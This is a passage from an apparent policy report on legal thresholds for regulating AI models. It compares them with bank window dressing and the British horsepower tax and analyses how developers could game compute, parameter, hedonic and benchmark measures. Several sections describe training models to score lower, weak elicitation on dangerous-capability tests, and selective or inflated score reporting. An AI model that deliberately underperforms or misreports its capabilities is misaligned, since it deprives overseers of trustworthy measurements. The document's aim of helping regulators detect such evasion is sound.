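The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, even when only a digital network connects them. APP did not combine servers on an ordinary network, even inside one building. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule could combine them, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

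The rules also shift the burden of proof to manufacturers by presuming that certain advanced chips belong in the upper category and are meant for data centres. The November rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The presumption resembles the EU's for models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Should a 16-bit operation count twice as much as an 8-bit one?

TPP gives a 16-bit operation twice the weight of an 8-bit one, whereas the EU counts operations equally at every precision. The weighting makes sense for chips. The H800 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way, while an equal count would give it two different ratings. The 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which KPMG quotes, weights operations the same way, with a threshold of 100 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits.

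Applying the same weighting by bits to models would reward developers for using lower precision. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 to 12 times as many training operations as DeepSeek-V3. If all of Llama's operations were 16-bit and all of DeepSeek-V3's were 8-bit, the weighting would double that ratio to about 23, even though lower precision did not halve what DeepSeek-V3 learned from each operation. A chip rating should reflect what the hardware could do at any precision, while a model's training compute should indicate what the training achieved. Counting all operations equally does this better, at least at the precisions developers commonly use.

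### The score for systemically important banks

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores the world's largest banks every year. Those with high scores are global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and they must hold extra capital. As the ECB (2023) explains, the score combines fourteen indicators in five categories. These are size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. Each category has a weight of 20 per cent:

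score = 10,000 × average of the bank's five category shares

A bank's category share is its part of the total for all banks in the sample. A bank with 1.3 per cent of the total in every category scores 130, which is the cut-off. Scores above the cut-off fall into five "buckets", each 100 points wide, and the capital requirement rises with each bucket. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the totals, the figures for each bank and the thresholds, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment* reports that the 2025 list had 29 banks, three of which had changed bucket.

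Economists call a sudden jump in cost at a threshold a notch. Naylor (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, puts the jump between buckets at 0.5 to 1 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, that is at least $5 billion of extra capital. A bank that scores 231 could avoid it by lowering its score by two points. If the requirement rose evenly across the bucket instead, the same change would reduce it by only about $100 million.

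The committee calculates scores from year-end figures, so a bank can lower its score by reducing some activities in December and resuming them in January, a practice known as window dressing. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik measured this in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021) by approximating the score every quarter for a large sample of EU banks. They found that G-SIBs shrank enough at year-end to reduce their capital surcharge or avoid the designation, mainly by cutting derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

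*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn and colleagues, 2022) found that the year-end reductions were larger at banks with more to gain from a lower score, and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Most banks end their financial year on 31 December, when many markets are quiet, but a seasonal lull alone would not explain the link with incentives.

Earlier studies covered too few banks and years, according to Naylor, who led a Basel Committee study with more data. In it, Naylor, Corrias and Welz conclude that banks' attempts to lower their G-SIB requirements contribute significantly to window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* attributes about half of the observed year-end contractions to these attempts. The other half presumably has different causes, so a regulator could not treat every December decline as evasion.

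Because the score uses shares, one bank's window dressing also changes other banks' scores. If ten banks are the same size and five of them shrink by 10 per cent at year-end, the total falls by 5 per cent and the other five banks' scores rise by about 5 per cent. An honest bank just below a threshold could move into a higher bucket as a result. Multilateral indices of models, such as GEKS, have the same defect.

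In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed calculating scores from averages over the year. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"* reports that the Committee favoured daily figures. A bank would then have to do less business all year to lower its score as much. However, the notches would remain, so banks would still have an incentive to stay just below a threshold.

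The IIF (2024), an association of financial firms, opposed daily or monthly averages and called the possibility of window dressing "remote", partly because scores are relative. Relative scoring reduces the benefit of window dressing when many banks shrink together, but a bank only a few points over the threshold can still benefit.

### The British horsepower tax

Britain taxed cars by horsepower from 1910, using a formula from the Royal Automobile Club (RAC). Grace's Guide's *RAC Horsepower* gives it as

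horsepower = *D*² × *n* / 2.5

*D* is the bore, the diameter of each cylinder in inches, and *n* is the number of cylinders. The formula leaves out the stroke, the distance each piston travels. It is based on a piston speed of about 1,000 feet per minute in all engines. In 1911, Commercial Motor's *The Rating of Petrol Engines* reported tests showing that piston speed increased with the ratio of stroke to bore.

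A manufacturer could therefore lengthen the cylinders to make an engine larger without increasing the tax. *What is the Ideal Stroke-Bore Ratio?* (Brockington, 1951) gives the average prewar ratio of stroke to bore as about 1.44 in Britain and 1.27 on the Continent. A four-cylinder engine with a 2.5-inch bore is rated at 10 horsepower at either ratio, but its capacity is about 1,160 cubic centimetres at the British ratio and about 1,020 at the Continental one. For engines of equal capacity, the British ratio lowered the tax by about 8 per cent compared with the Continental ratio.

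The tax's design caused problems. Motor Sport Magazine's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* blames the tax for restricting the development of British engines. A 1945 newspaper report, *Motor Car Tax*, predicted that manufacturers who wanted to export would welcome a change. An engineering paper, *A Review of Contemporary British Passenger Car Engines*, reports that many designers considered the formula "a millstone around their necks".

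In 1947 the government began to tax new cars by engine capacity, at £1 per 100 cubic centimetres. The new measure included the stroke, 36 years after the tests had shown that it mattered. Cars already on the road kept their old ratings. By the early 1950s British engines were moving towards a shorter stroke, which suggests that the old tax had influenced their shape. Capacity was still a proxy, since engines of equal capacity can differ in power.

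### How far do these cases apply to AI models?

AI developers will probably design to the formula too, since training compute leaves out some things that make a model capable, as the RAC formula left out the stroke. But it would be harder to prove that a law had changed the design of AI models. British engines differed from Continental ones, which were not subject to the same tax, whereas leading AI developers usually train one model for the many countries where they sell. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs also save money, so developers have reason to use them even without the law.

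A bank can shrink its balance sheet for a few days at year-end and then restore it. This window dressing has no close equivalent for training compute, because a developer cannot undo computation it has already used. A capability test is more like a bank's year-end report, because it measures a model on a particular occasion. Averaging would be less useful for capability tests than for bank balance sheets, which exist every day of the year, because a new model's legal status has to be settled around the time of its release.

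The problem with notches applies directly to AI, because the EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP rather than rising gradually with compute. A developer planning to use 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily cut 2 per cent. One planning to use 3 × 10²⁵ would have to give up two thirds of its training compute and would lose much more capability. Developers planning to train just above the threshold are therefore the most likely to avoid it. Their incentive is also probably weaker than it was for Nvidia, which risked losing sales in a whole country, or for a bank facing billions of dollars in extra capital requirements, because AI laws generally still let the developer sell the model.

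AI regulators would find avoidance harder to detect than their counterparts did. An inspector can measure a cylinder, and a laboratory can test a chip. But a regulator checking how much compute was used in past training would have to rely mainly on records kept by the developer or its cloud provider. Researchers could detect window dressing because banks repeatedly publish comparable figures, whereas few AI models come near the legal thresholds, and each has only one training history. If three developers in a year reported 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a regulator would have reason to look more closely, but that alone would not show that any of them had avoided the law.

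## How could firms game each measure?

A firm games a measure when it lowers its model's reading to avoid a legal duty but leaves the model about as capable as before. Some ways of doing this are free, such as choosing a favourable definition of a parameter, while others would lose the firm money or customers. Firms also have a reason to raise capability scores, because high scores help to sell models.

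Genuine efficiency gains, such as a mixture-of-experts design that saves compute, can lower a measurement as much as gaming does. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the model developer Cohere, counts it as gaming when a developer limits compute to stay below a threshold and improves the model by other means. But the finished model looks the same whatever the motive, so a more useful test is whether the change would have been worthwhile without the law. If so, the threshold is outdated and the regulator should adjust it; if not, a tighter definition or a penalty may help.

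A clear definition also shows firms exactly where the legal limit is. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn from experience and copy profitable rivals. When the rule went from ambiguous to precise, the share of firms just inside the limit rose from 37 to 41 per cent. The firms' costs and habits are assumptions, so the simulation shows only that this effect is possible.

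### Parameters

Developers control both the total and active parameter counts when they design a model. Under a threshold for active parameters, a developer could move more of the model into experts that stay idle for most tokens. This would lower the active count without reducing capability, and the main drawback would be higher memory use. Developers are already building sparser models, so the threshold would reward an existing practice. A threshold for total parameters is harder to game this way because removing experts usually makes a model worse.

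Combining total and active parameter counts makes gaming harder but still possible. If a law set a limit of 150 billion on their geometric mean, DeepSeek-V3 would exceed it at 158 billion. Reducing its active parameters from 37 billion to 33 billion would lower the mean to 149 billion, probably with little loss of capability.

A firm can lower its reported parameter count without changing the model by choosing which components to include. DeepSeek-V3's active count, for example, drops to about 20 billion if it includes only the routed experts. A legal definition that lists every component would prevent this, and an inspector could check the figure against the model's files. Products built from several models are harder to measure. Cohere describes systems in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. Adding up all the models may overstate the scale of such a system, and counting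 each alone may understate it.

### Which compute goes uncounted?

Under a compute threshold, a developer benefits from moving work into categories that the law doesn't count. The EU excludes the compute used to train a teacher model and to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. On a literal reading, a developer could therefore publish the text its own model had generated and stop counting the compute behind it. In the earlier invented example, this would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP off Gemma 3 27B's total, but the developer's rivals could also use the data. The exemption for synthetic data exists because synthetic text is hard to recognise. A provider knows which text it generated, so the exemption could leave out that text and still serve its purpose.

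Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose several corrections, some of which would create new problems. They recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant gain in performance from about 14.4 per cent. But if the EU used this rule, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tune it with another 14 per cent and reach a total of 1.03 × 10²⁵ without legally crossing the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, because the fine-tuning would not count. Counting all later training from the first operation, as current laws generally do, avoids creating a second threshold that firms could game.

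For models that reuse another model's knowledge, including distilled ones, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold. The full tenfold adjustment would raise Gemma's figure from 2.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold. It would catch developers who use distillation to stay under the threshold, but also penalise those who distil simply to make a cheaper product. Some teacher models improve their students far more than others do, so a flat factor would be wrong for most models.

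A developer can also shift computation from training to answering. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. If each 1,000-token answer took 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 normally uses, the extra compute would cancel out the saving on a training run of DeepSeek-V3's size after about 450 million answers. This would be wasteful for a popular chatbot, but it could suit a company that uses a model internally for a few valuable tasks. Training compute would not reflect the resulting ability, but tests that give the model plenty of time to reason would reveal it.

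### Where does one model end and the next begin?

If the count of training compute restarted at zero with each new version, a developer could stay below the threshold by releasing often. The Commission treats versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a developer could reset the total only by discarding its earlier training, which would make the new model worse or more expensive.

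Timing is harder to regulate. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer that updates a model continuously may never make a single decision to use 10²⁵ FLOP. They suggest that the developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a training plan that it expects will pass the threshold within a defined period. The developer would still control the plan, so the regulator would also need a running total of the compute used, to compare with the plan.

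### Checking a developer's own figures

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them. The EU's 30 per cent margin of error also lets an honest developer report a figure below the threshold for a model whose true compute is above it. A law could close this gap by applying the threshold to the top of the error range.

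Requiring two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's design, is an easy way to find mistakes. But Erben and colleagues note that the methods can differ by up to a factor of two for legitimate reasons, and they would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could therefore understate its compute threefold in one estimate without creating a gap large enough to count as evidence. If it falsified both estimates to match, there would be no gap. They suggest a third estimate based on energy use, which the EU already requires developers to document, but developers supply that figure too.

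Cloud companies already record chip types, chip-hours and power use for billing, and these records come from outside the developer, at least when the two are separate firms. Ansari rates the records as a check that regulators could use now. They don't cover a developer's own data centres, and each cloud company sees only the work done on its own machines. Erben and colleagues add that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign governments' help or the developers' consent. They suggest encouraging developers to request the records themselves as proof of compliance.

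Records of chip use also give only an upper limit on the amount of computation, and that limit depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The regulator would still need to know how the developer had used the chips.

Whistleblowers can reveal information missing from the records, including undeclared training runs. Erben and colleagues point out that the EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act, and they suggest secure channels for anonymous reports. A large training run is difficult to keep secret within a company because it involves many engineers and a large budget. But regulators can't rely on someone coming forward, and the absence of a report doesn't prove that the figures are right.

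### Models that seem too good for their compute

Erben and colleagues also propose investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. This needs no confidential data, but it produces many false alarms because efficiency varies so much even among models whose compute is declared honestly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. They regressed MMLU-Pro results on training compute, release period and developer. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th.

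A model of middling efficiency would therefore have to understate its compute about 6.4-fold (the square root of 41) to look as efficient as one at the 90th percentile. Suppose that a regulator flags everything above that level, that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that 10 developers in 1,000 understate their compute threefold. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
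|---|---|---|
| Honest figures | 99 | 891 |
| Compute understated threefold | 3 | 7 |

Only about 3 per cent of the flagged models would have false figures, and the regulator would miss most of the dishonest developers. It could not punish anyone on this evidence. The flag is still a good reason to test a model, because a model that is surprisingly capable for its compute may be just as dangerous if its figures are true.

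Some developers would also attract suspicion repeatedly just because they use compute efficiently. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers' models, while DeepSeek's use it 2.3 times as efficiently. Adjusting for each developer's record would reduce these false alarms, but a developer that had always understated its compute would then look normal.

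### Hedonic measures

A firm can lower a hedonic reading by changing the characteristics it reports or by influencing the coefficients. If the regression explains price, the firm's own list prices are part of the data. If a developer that sells a tenth of the models in the sample halves their list prices, the geometric average of all the fitted prices falls by about 7 per cent. The cut costs the developer a lot if customers pay the list price, but little if large customers have private contracts. The regulator should therefore use average revenue per token, which a firm can report in confidence.

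Bundling can leave a model without a separate price. If a company sells a model only as part of an office software subscription, outsiders can't tell how much of the fee pays for the model. Companies bundle products for ordinary commercial reasons, so banning the practice would go too far. A regression that explains capability avoids the problem because it doesn't use prices.

Either kind of regression can give a wrong reading if a developer doesn't disclose all of a model's relevant characteristics. In the invented five-model example, distillation raised the capability reading by half, so a developer could lower its model's reading by a third just by not mentioning it. A simple remedy is for the regulator to assign each undisclosed characteristic the value that gives the highest plausible reading. Developers would then have a reason to disclose the true value, and the regulator would have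 to audit only the disclosures that lowered a reading.

Even with full disclosure, a hedonic measure ignores factors specific to each model, which Mertens and colleagues found accounted for 32 to 47 per cent of the variation in performance, depending on the sample. A developer near the threshold would therefore have reason to spend its next dollar on those factors, perhaps on better data or more careful fine-tuning. These are also the best ways to improve a product for honest reasons, so no disclosure rule could show whether a developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

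A firm that contributes many models to the sample has more influence on the coefficients. The regulator could give each firm equal total weight, however many versions it sells, and exclude a firm's own models when calculating that firm's coefficients. The second rule would give firms slightly different formulas, which is hard to defend in court. It would be simpler to fix the coefficients for a year or two at a time, so that firms could influence them only when they are updated.

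### High scores for customers

A capability index can give firms reasons both to raise and to lower their scores. Customers and investors treat a high score as a sign of quality, but under a law based on capability, a high score also brings legal duties. Most of the evidence so far concerns scores that are too high, because few developers have had a legal reason to want low ones.

The best-documented case is the voting site Chatbot Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to publish. Choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and two different versions of another, which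 scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputes the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' scores have overlapping error ranges. LMArena puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less reliable. They depend on an assumed spread between versions, and the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place but about 50 points for 20 in another. Eight of its thirteen authors also worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

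In the running example, an 11-point gain would not change the order of the three models, since the smallest gap is 20 points. A 38-point gain, as large as the gap between the two versions, would put DeepSeek-V3 ahead of Gemma. Even an 11-point gain could matter for a legal threshold.

Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

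Arena has since tightened its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which Arena updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several private versions, but a model's score now stays preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A law would need a similar rule, with penalties for false statements.

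### How common is selective reporting?

Outsiders can rarely check a published score, because usually only one party has reported it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, a single party reported all the results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons.

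Test settings also affect scores, so these differences don't prove manipulation. But developers disclose very little about their settings. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported results, the developers' reports contained none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' contained 17 per cent on average.

Developers can also inflate scores without intending to deceive. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most had a published score higher than their median score across a range of reasonable instructions. A developer may report the score from the instruction that worked best during development.

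Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with estimates from other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming. This is evidence against large differences between developers in how much they game benchmarks. But if every developer inflated its scores on a benchmark equally, the inflation would mostly appear in their equation as an easier benchmark, so the test could miss gaming that all developers share.

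### Does reputation prevent low scores?

A developer that wants a low score can test the model badly, which researchers call weak elicitation, or train it to do worse. Weak elicitation does the developer much less harm because it leaves the product unchanged. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that reputation discourages both, which is plausible for a flagship model that the developer advertises with the same benchmarks but much less convincing in several other situations.

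A developer whose model scores just above a threshold needs to lower the score only slightly to fall below it. If the limit were GPT-4o's score of 0.99, a model at 1.05 could escape by losing two percentage points on GPQA Diamond. Customers would hardly notice a drop that small, and it could easily be due to chance.

The developer can also show customers and regulators different results. It might advertise a score achieved with its best tools and submit a lower one from a basic setup, and both could be accurate. For dangerous abilities, concern for reputation may even encourage low scores, because doing poorly on a test of how well the model helps with biological weapons loses few sales and makes the model look safer.

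Reputation does the least to discourage gaming when a company keeps a model internal. The model has no customers to disappoint, the company can choose which achievements to mention to investors, and outsiders can't buy access to repeat the test. But an internal model can still be stolen or do harm inside the company. Compute is a better trigger for regulation here, because using chips and electricity leaves records even if the company never sells the model.

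Some evidence suggests that scores come out low when this suits the testers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed to have improved models' reasoning. The replicators found no improvement, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were well below earlier published ones. Those researchers wanted a striking result, but a company avoiding regulation would have a similar motive to report low scores.

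### Checks on test results

Developers want high scores for marketing but low scores for regulation, so the law could count the highest score that a developer has submitted or published anywhere. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold then couldn't advertise a score above it. It could still advertise its results on other benchmarks, so the regulator should be able to add any test that appears in the marketing.

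Another remedy is to make every result permanent. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the Open LLM Leaderboard published each submitted model's results and did not allow later changes. It tested 4,576 open models before it closed. Singh and colleagues recommend the same rule for Chatbot Arena, and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. With a complete record, a regulator could detect a developer that ran a test ten times and submitted the lowest result.

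Hidden test sets make it harder to train a model on the questions, whether to raise or lower its score. But *LLM Olympiad* (2026) warns that hidden tests also make results harder for outsiders to examine, and that developers can still experiment in private and disclose only what suits them. A developer that disputes its score would also want to see the questions. The regulator could not reuse those questions, so it would need enough of them to retire some after each challenge.

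The regulator can also run the tests itself. Repeating the developer's stated method, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, would catch a false report. But if the developer used a weak method and described it honestly, the regulator would get the same low score. The regulator should therefore be free to use better methods, including any that the developer offers its customers.

The regulator needs a detailed description of a method to judge whether it was weak. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological risks often gave too little detail to show whether a different setup would have produced higher scores. It recommends that developers state in advance what results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. That would make it harder for them to explain away a worrying score.

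A regulator could also adapt Ho and colleagues' comparison for detecting inflated scores to look for deliberately lowered ones. The regulator would estimate a model's capability once from the official tests and once from other benchmarks. A much lower official estimate would justify a closer look, although a model with an unusual mix of strengths could show the same pattern without any gaming.

All these checks concern the measurement, but a regulator can also respond to harm. In He's simulation, combining random variation in audits with a backstop triggered by signs of harm reduced both harm and crowding near the limit, without more audits. Removing the backstop raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197 on the simulation's scale, while removing the random variation raised it only to 0.179. The backstop works only if the regulator can see harm early enough to act. That may be realistic for fraud or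 faulty advice, but a rare catastrophe might give no clear sign before it happens.

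## How could the measures be combined?

A law can combine two measures by covering every model that exceeds both thresholds, or every model that exceeds at least one. Requiring both spares more harmless models, while requiring only one misses fewer dangerous models. For example, the EU's compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability index, with GPT-4o's score as the threshold, covers DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama 3.1 405B. A law would therefore cover these two models only if exceeding one threshold were enough.

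Suppose that a compute threshold covers 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, that a capability test covers 90 and 10 per cent, and that their errors are independent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the choice matters:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 80% | 20% |
| Test alone | 90% | 10% |
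| Both | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| Either | 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 98% | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% |

In practice, both measures would miss some of the same models. A small model that specialises in cyberattacks, for example, could take little compute to train and also score badly on general benchmarks, so a law that covered any model that reached the threshold on either measure would still miss it.

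### Compute as a filter for testing

Heim and Koessler would test only models above a compute threshold and let the results determine the safeguards, so a model would face the heaviest duties only if it exceeded the threshold and its test results called for them. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which an expert group wrote for the state's governor in 2025, also favoured compute among measures of cost but advised combining it with other kinds of measure.

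If the filter were set at 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would test only Llama of the three example models. Llama would score below GPT-4o, so none of the three would face the heavier duties, and the regulator would never learn that DeepSeek-V3 scores higher. The filter should therefore be well below the level at which compute alone would justify heavy duties. A filter at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would include all three models.

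A lower filter means more tests, but basic tests are cheap. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) based its forecasts on data in which 19 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2023 and only 4 had exceeded 10²⁵. At Hobbhahn and colleagues' limit of $1,000 per benchmark, running four benchmarks on 100 extra models would cost at most $400,000. Only the models with high scores would need expensive tests, such as tests of whether they can help a novice make a biological weapon.

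Erben and colleagues suggest a series of notifications that would fit this sequence. A developer would notify the regulator when it commits chips to a training run, again when training ends, and once more when the model is final. The first notice would leave time to protect the model against theft, and the later ones would prompt the tests. They also mention asking developers to predict test results. A developer whose predictions were badly wrong could face extra requirements, because it would have shown that it doesn't understand how its models will behave.

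### Rebuttal and designation

The EU's rebuttal and designation procedures both correct errors in its compute threshold, but rebuttal is more likely to happen because the developer has the model, the test results and a reason to object. To designate a model, the Commission has to notice it and gather the evidence itself.

Rebuttal is difficult early on because the developer has to notify the Commission before the model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer could compare the planned design with existing models. Once the model is finished, the Commission could make the outcome more predictable by accepting any rebuttal in which the model scores at least a fixed margin below the reference model on a capability index. If the margin were 0.26, twice the standard deviation caused by test noise in the European index, Llama would qualify because it scored 0.47 below GPT-4o, but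 Mistral Large would not because it scored only 0.05 below.

The same index could shift the burden of proof for models that used less compute. If scoring above the reference model also created a presumption of systemic risk, DeepSeek would have to show that DeepSeek-V3 was safe enough, and the European Commission would not need to build a case for designating it. Designating such models is currently a matter of judgement. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

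### Thresholds that follow the largest model

A threshold can also rise as the industry trains larger models. Erben and colleagues give the example of a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold, as opposed to an absolute one such as 10²⁵ FLOP. A frontier-connected threshold suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

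For DeepSeek-V3, the result would depend on how the law defined the largest run. When DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, the largest run in Kumar and Manning's data was for Google's Gemini Ultra, released in 2023, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above every careful estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If the law had considered only models released in 2024, the largest run in the data would have been GPT-4o's, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would then have been 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the range of estimates for DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

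A regulator could collect the compute figures in confidence, but any competitor could multiply the published threshold by ten to work out the leader's training compute. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers could disclose information selectively to move the threshold, and that companies would find it hard to plan around. They suggest basing the threshold on the general trend in frontier training compute instead of one run, which should make it more predictable and harder to manipulate. Even then, a model would eventually drop out of the law's scope because others had grown, even though it was still as dangerous as before.

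### How many models would each threshold cover?

Kumar and Manning started from the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying the assumptions. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

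| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row cannot be compared directly with the others because it counts only one year's releases. The medians for 10²⁶ FLOP imply about 17 new models in 2026, close to the 15 for the frontier-connected threshold, but about 34 in 2028.

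A short derivation from Kumar and Manning's assumptions shows why the last row hardly changes. Let *L* be the compute of the year's largest model and *s* its share of all the compute that goes into models released that year, so the total is *L*/*s*. In the typical case, models up to half the largest size account for half of the total, models up to a tenth of it for a tenth, and so on. Models with sizes between *m* and *m* + *dm* then account for *dm*/*s* of compute, and dividing by *m* gives their number. Adding these up from *L*/10 to *L* gives

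number of models = ln(10) / *s* ≈ 2.3 / *s*

The middle value that Kumar and Manning assume for *s* is about 16 per cent, which gives between 14 and 15 models. Growth in compute does not change this number. It rises only if the largest model takes a smaller share of the total, which happens when more companies train models of nearly the same size.

The forecasts are uncertain in ways that the intervals don't capture. Kumar and Manning's method reproduced the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its intervals, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because they had fitted it to data from those years. Their database also omits many less prominent models but includes some that will never reach the European market. Erben and colleagues' projections for 10²⁵ FLOP, covering dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

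In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶ (cited by Kumar and Manning). A year later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

### Revenue and spending

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. They suggested a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. In their view, training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and many of the risks depend on how the company operates, including what it does with unreleased models. The California Report was more sceptical of triggers based on the developer, because a small company can build a powerful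 model and a large one may do little work on AI.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines compute, revenue and spending. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier keeps the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents |
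| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether the safeguards are adequate |

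Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House had not voted on it by mid-September, when none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing similar duties, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among its targets.

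The bill follows Ball and Ramakrishnan only in part, because a company's finances affect only how heavy its duties are. Its safety framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta has more than enough revenue for the top tier, but training Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would not have made it a frontier developer. The bill also has no equivalent of the EU's designation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model exceeded the compute threshold.

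Requiring both revenue and spending leaves gaps. A start-up that had spent $20 billion but earned less than $50 million in three years would stay in the lowest tier. The $1 billion spending threshold is also high compared with the cost of training. At $7 million to $17 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million to $170 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 6 to 14 of them. In practice, salaries and experiments would use up much of the money, so the company would reach the threshold after training fewer models.

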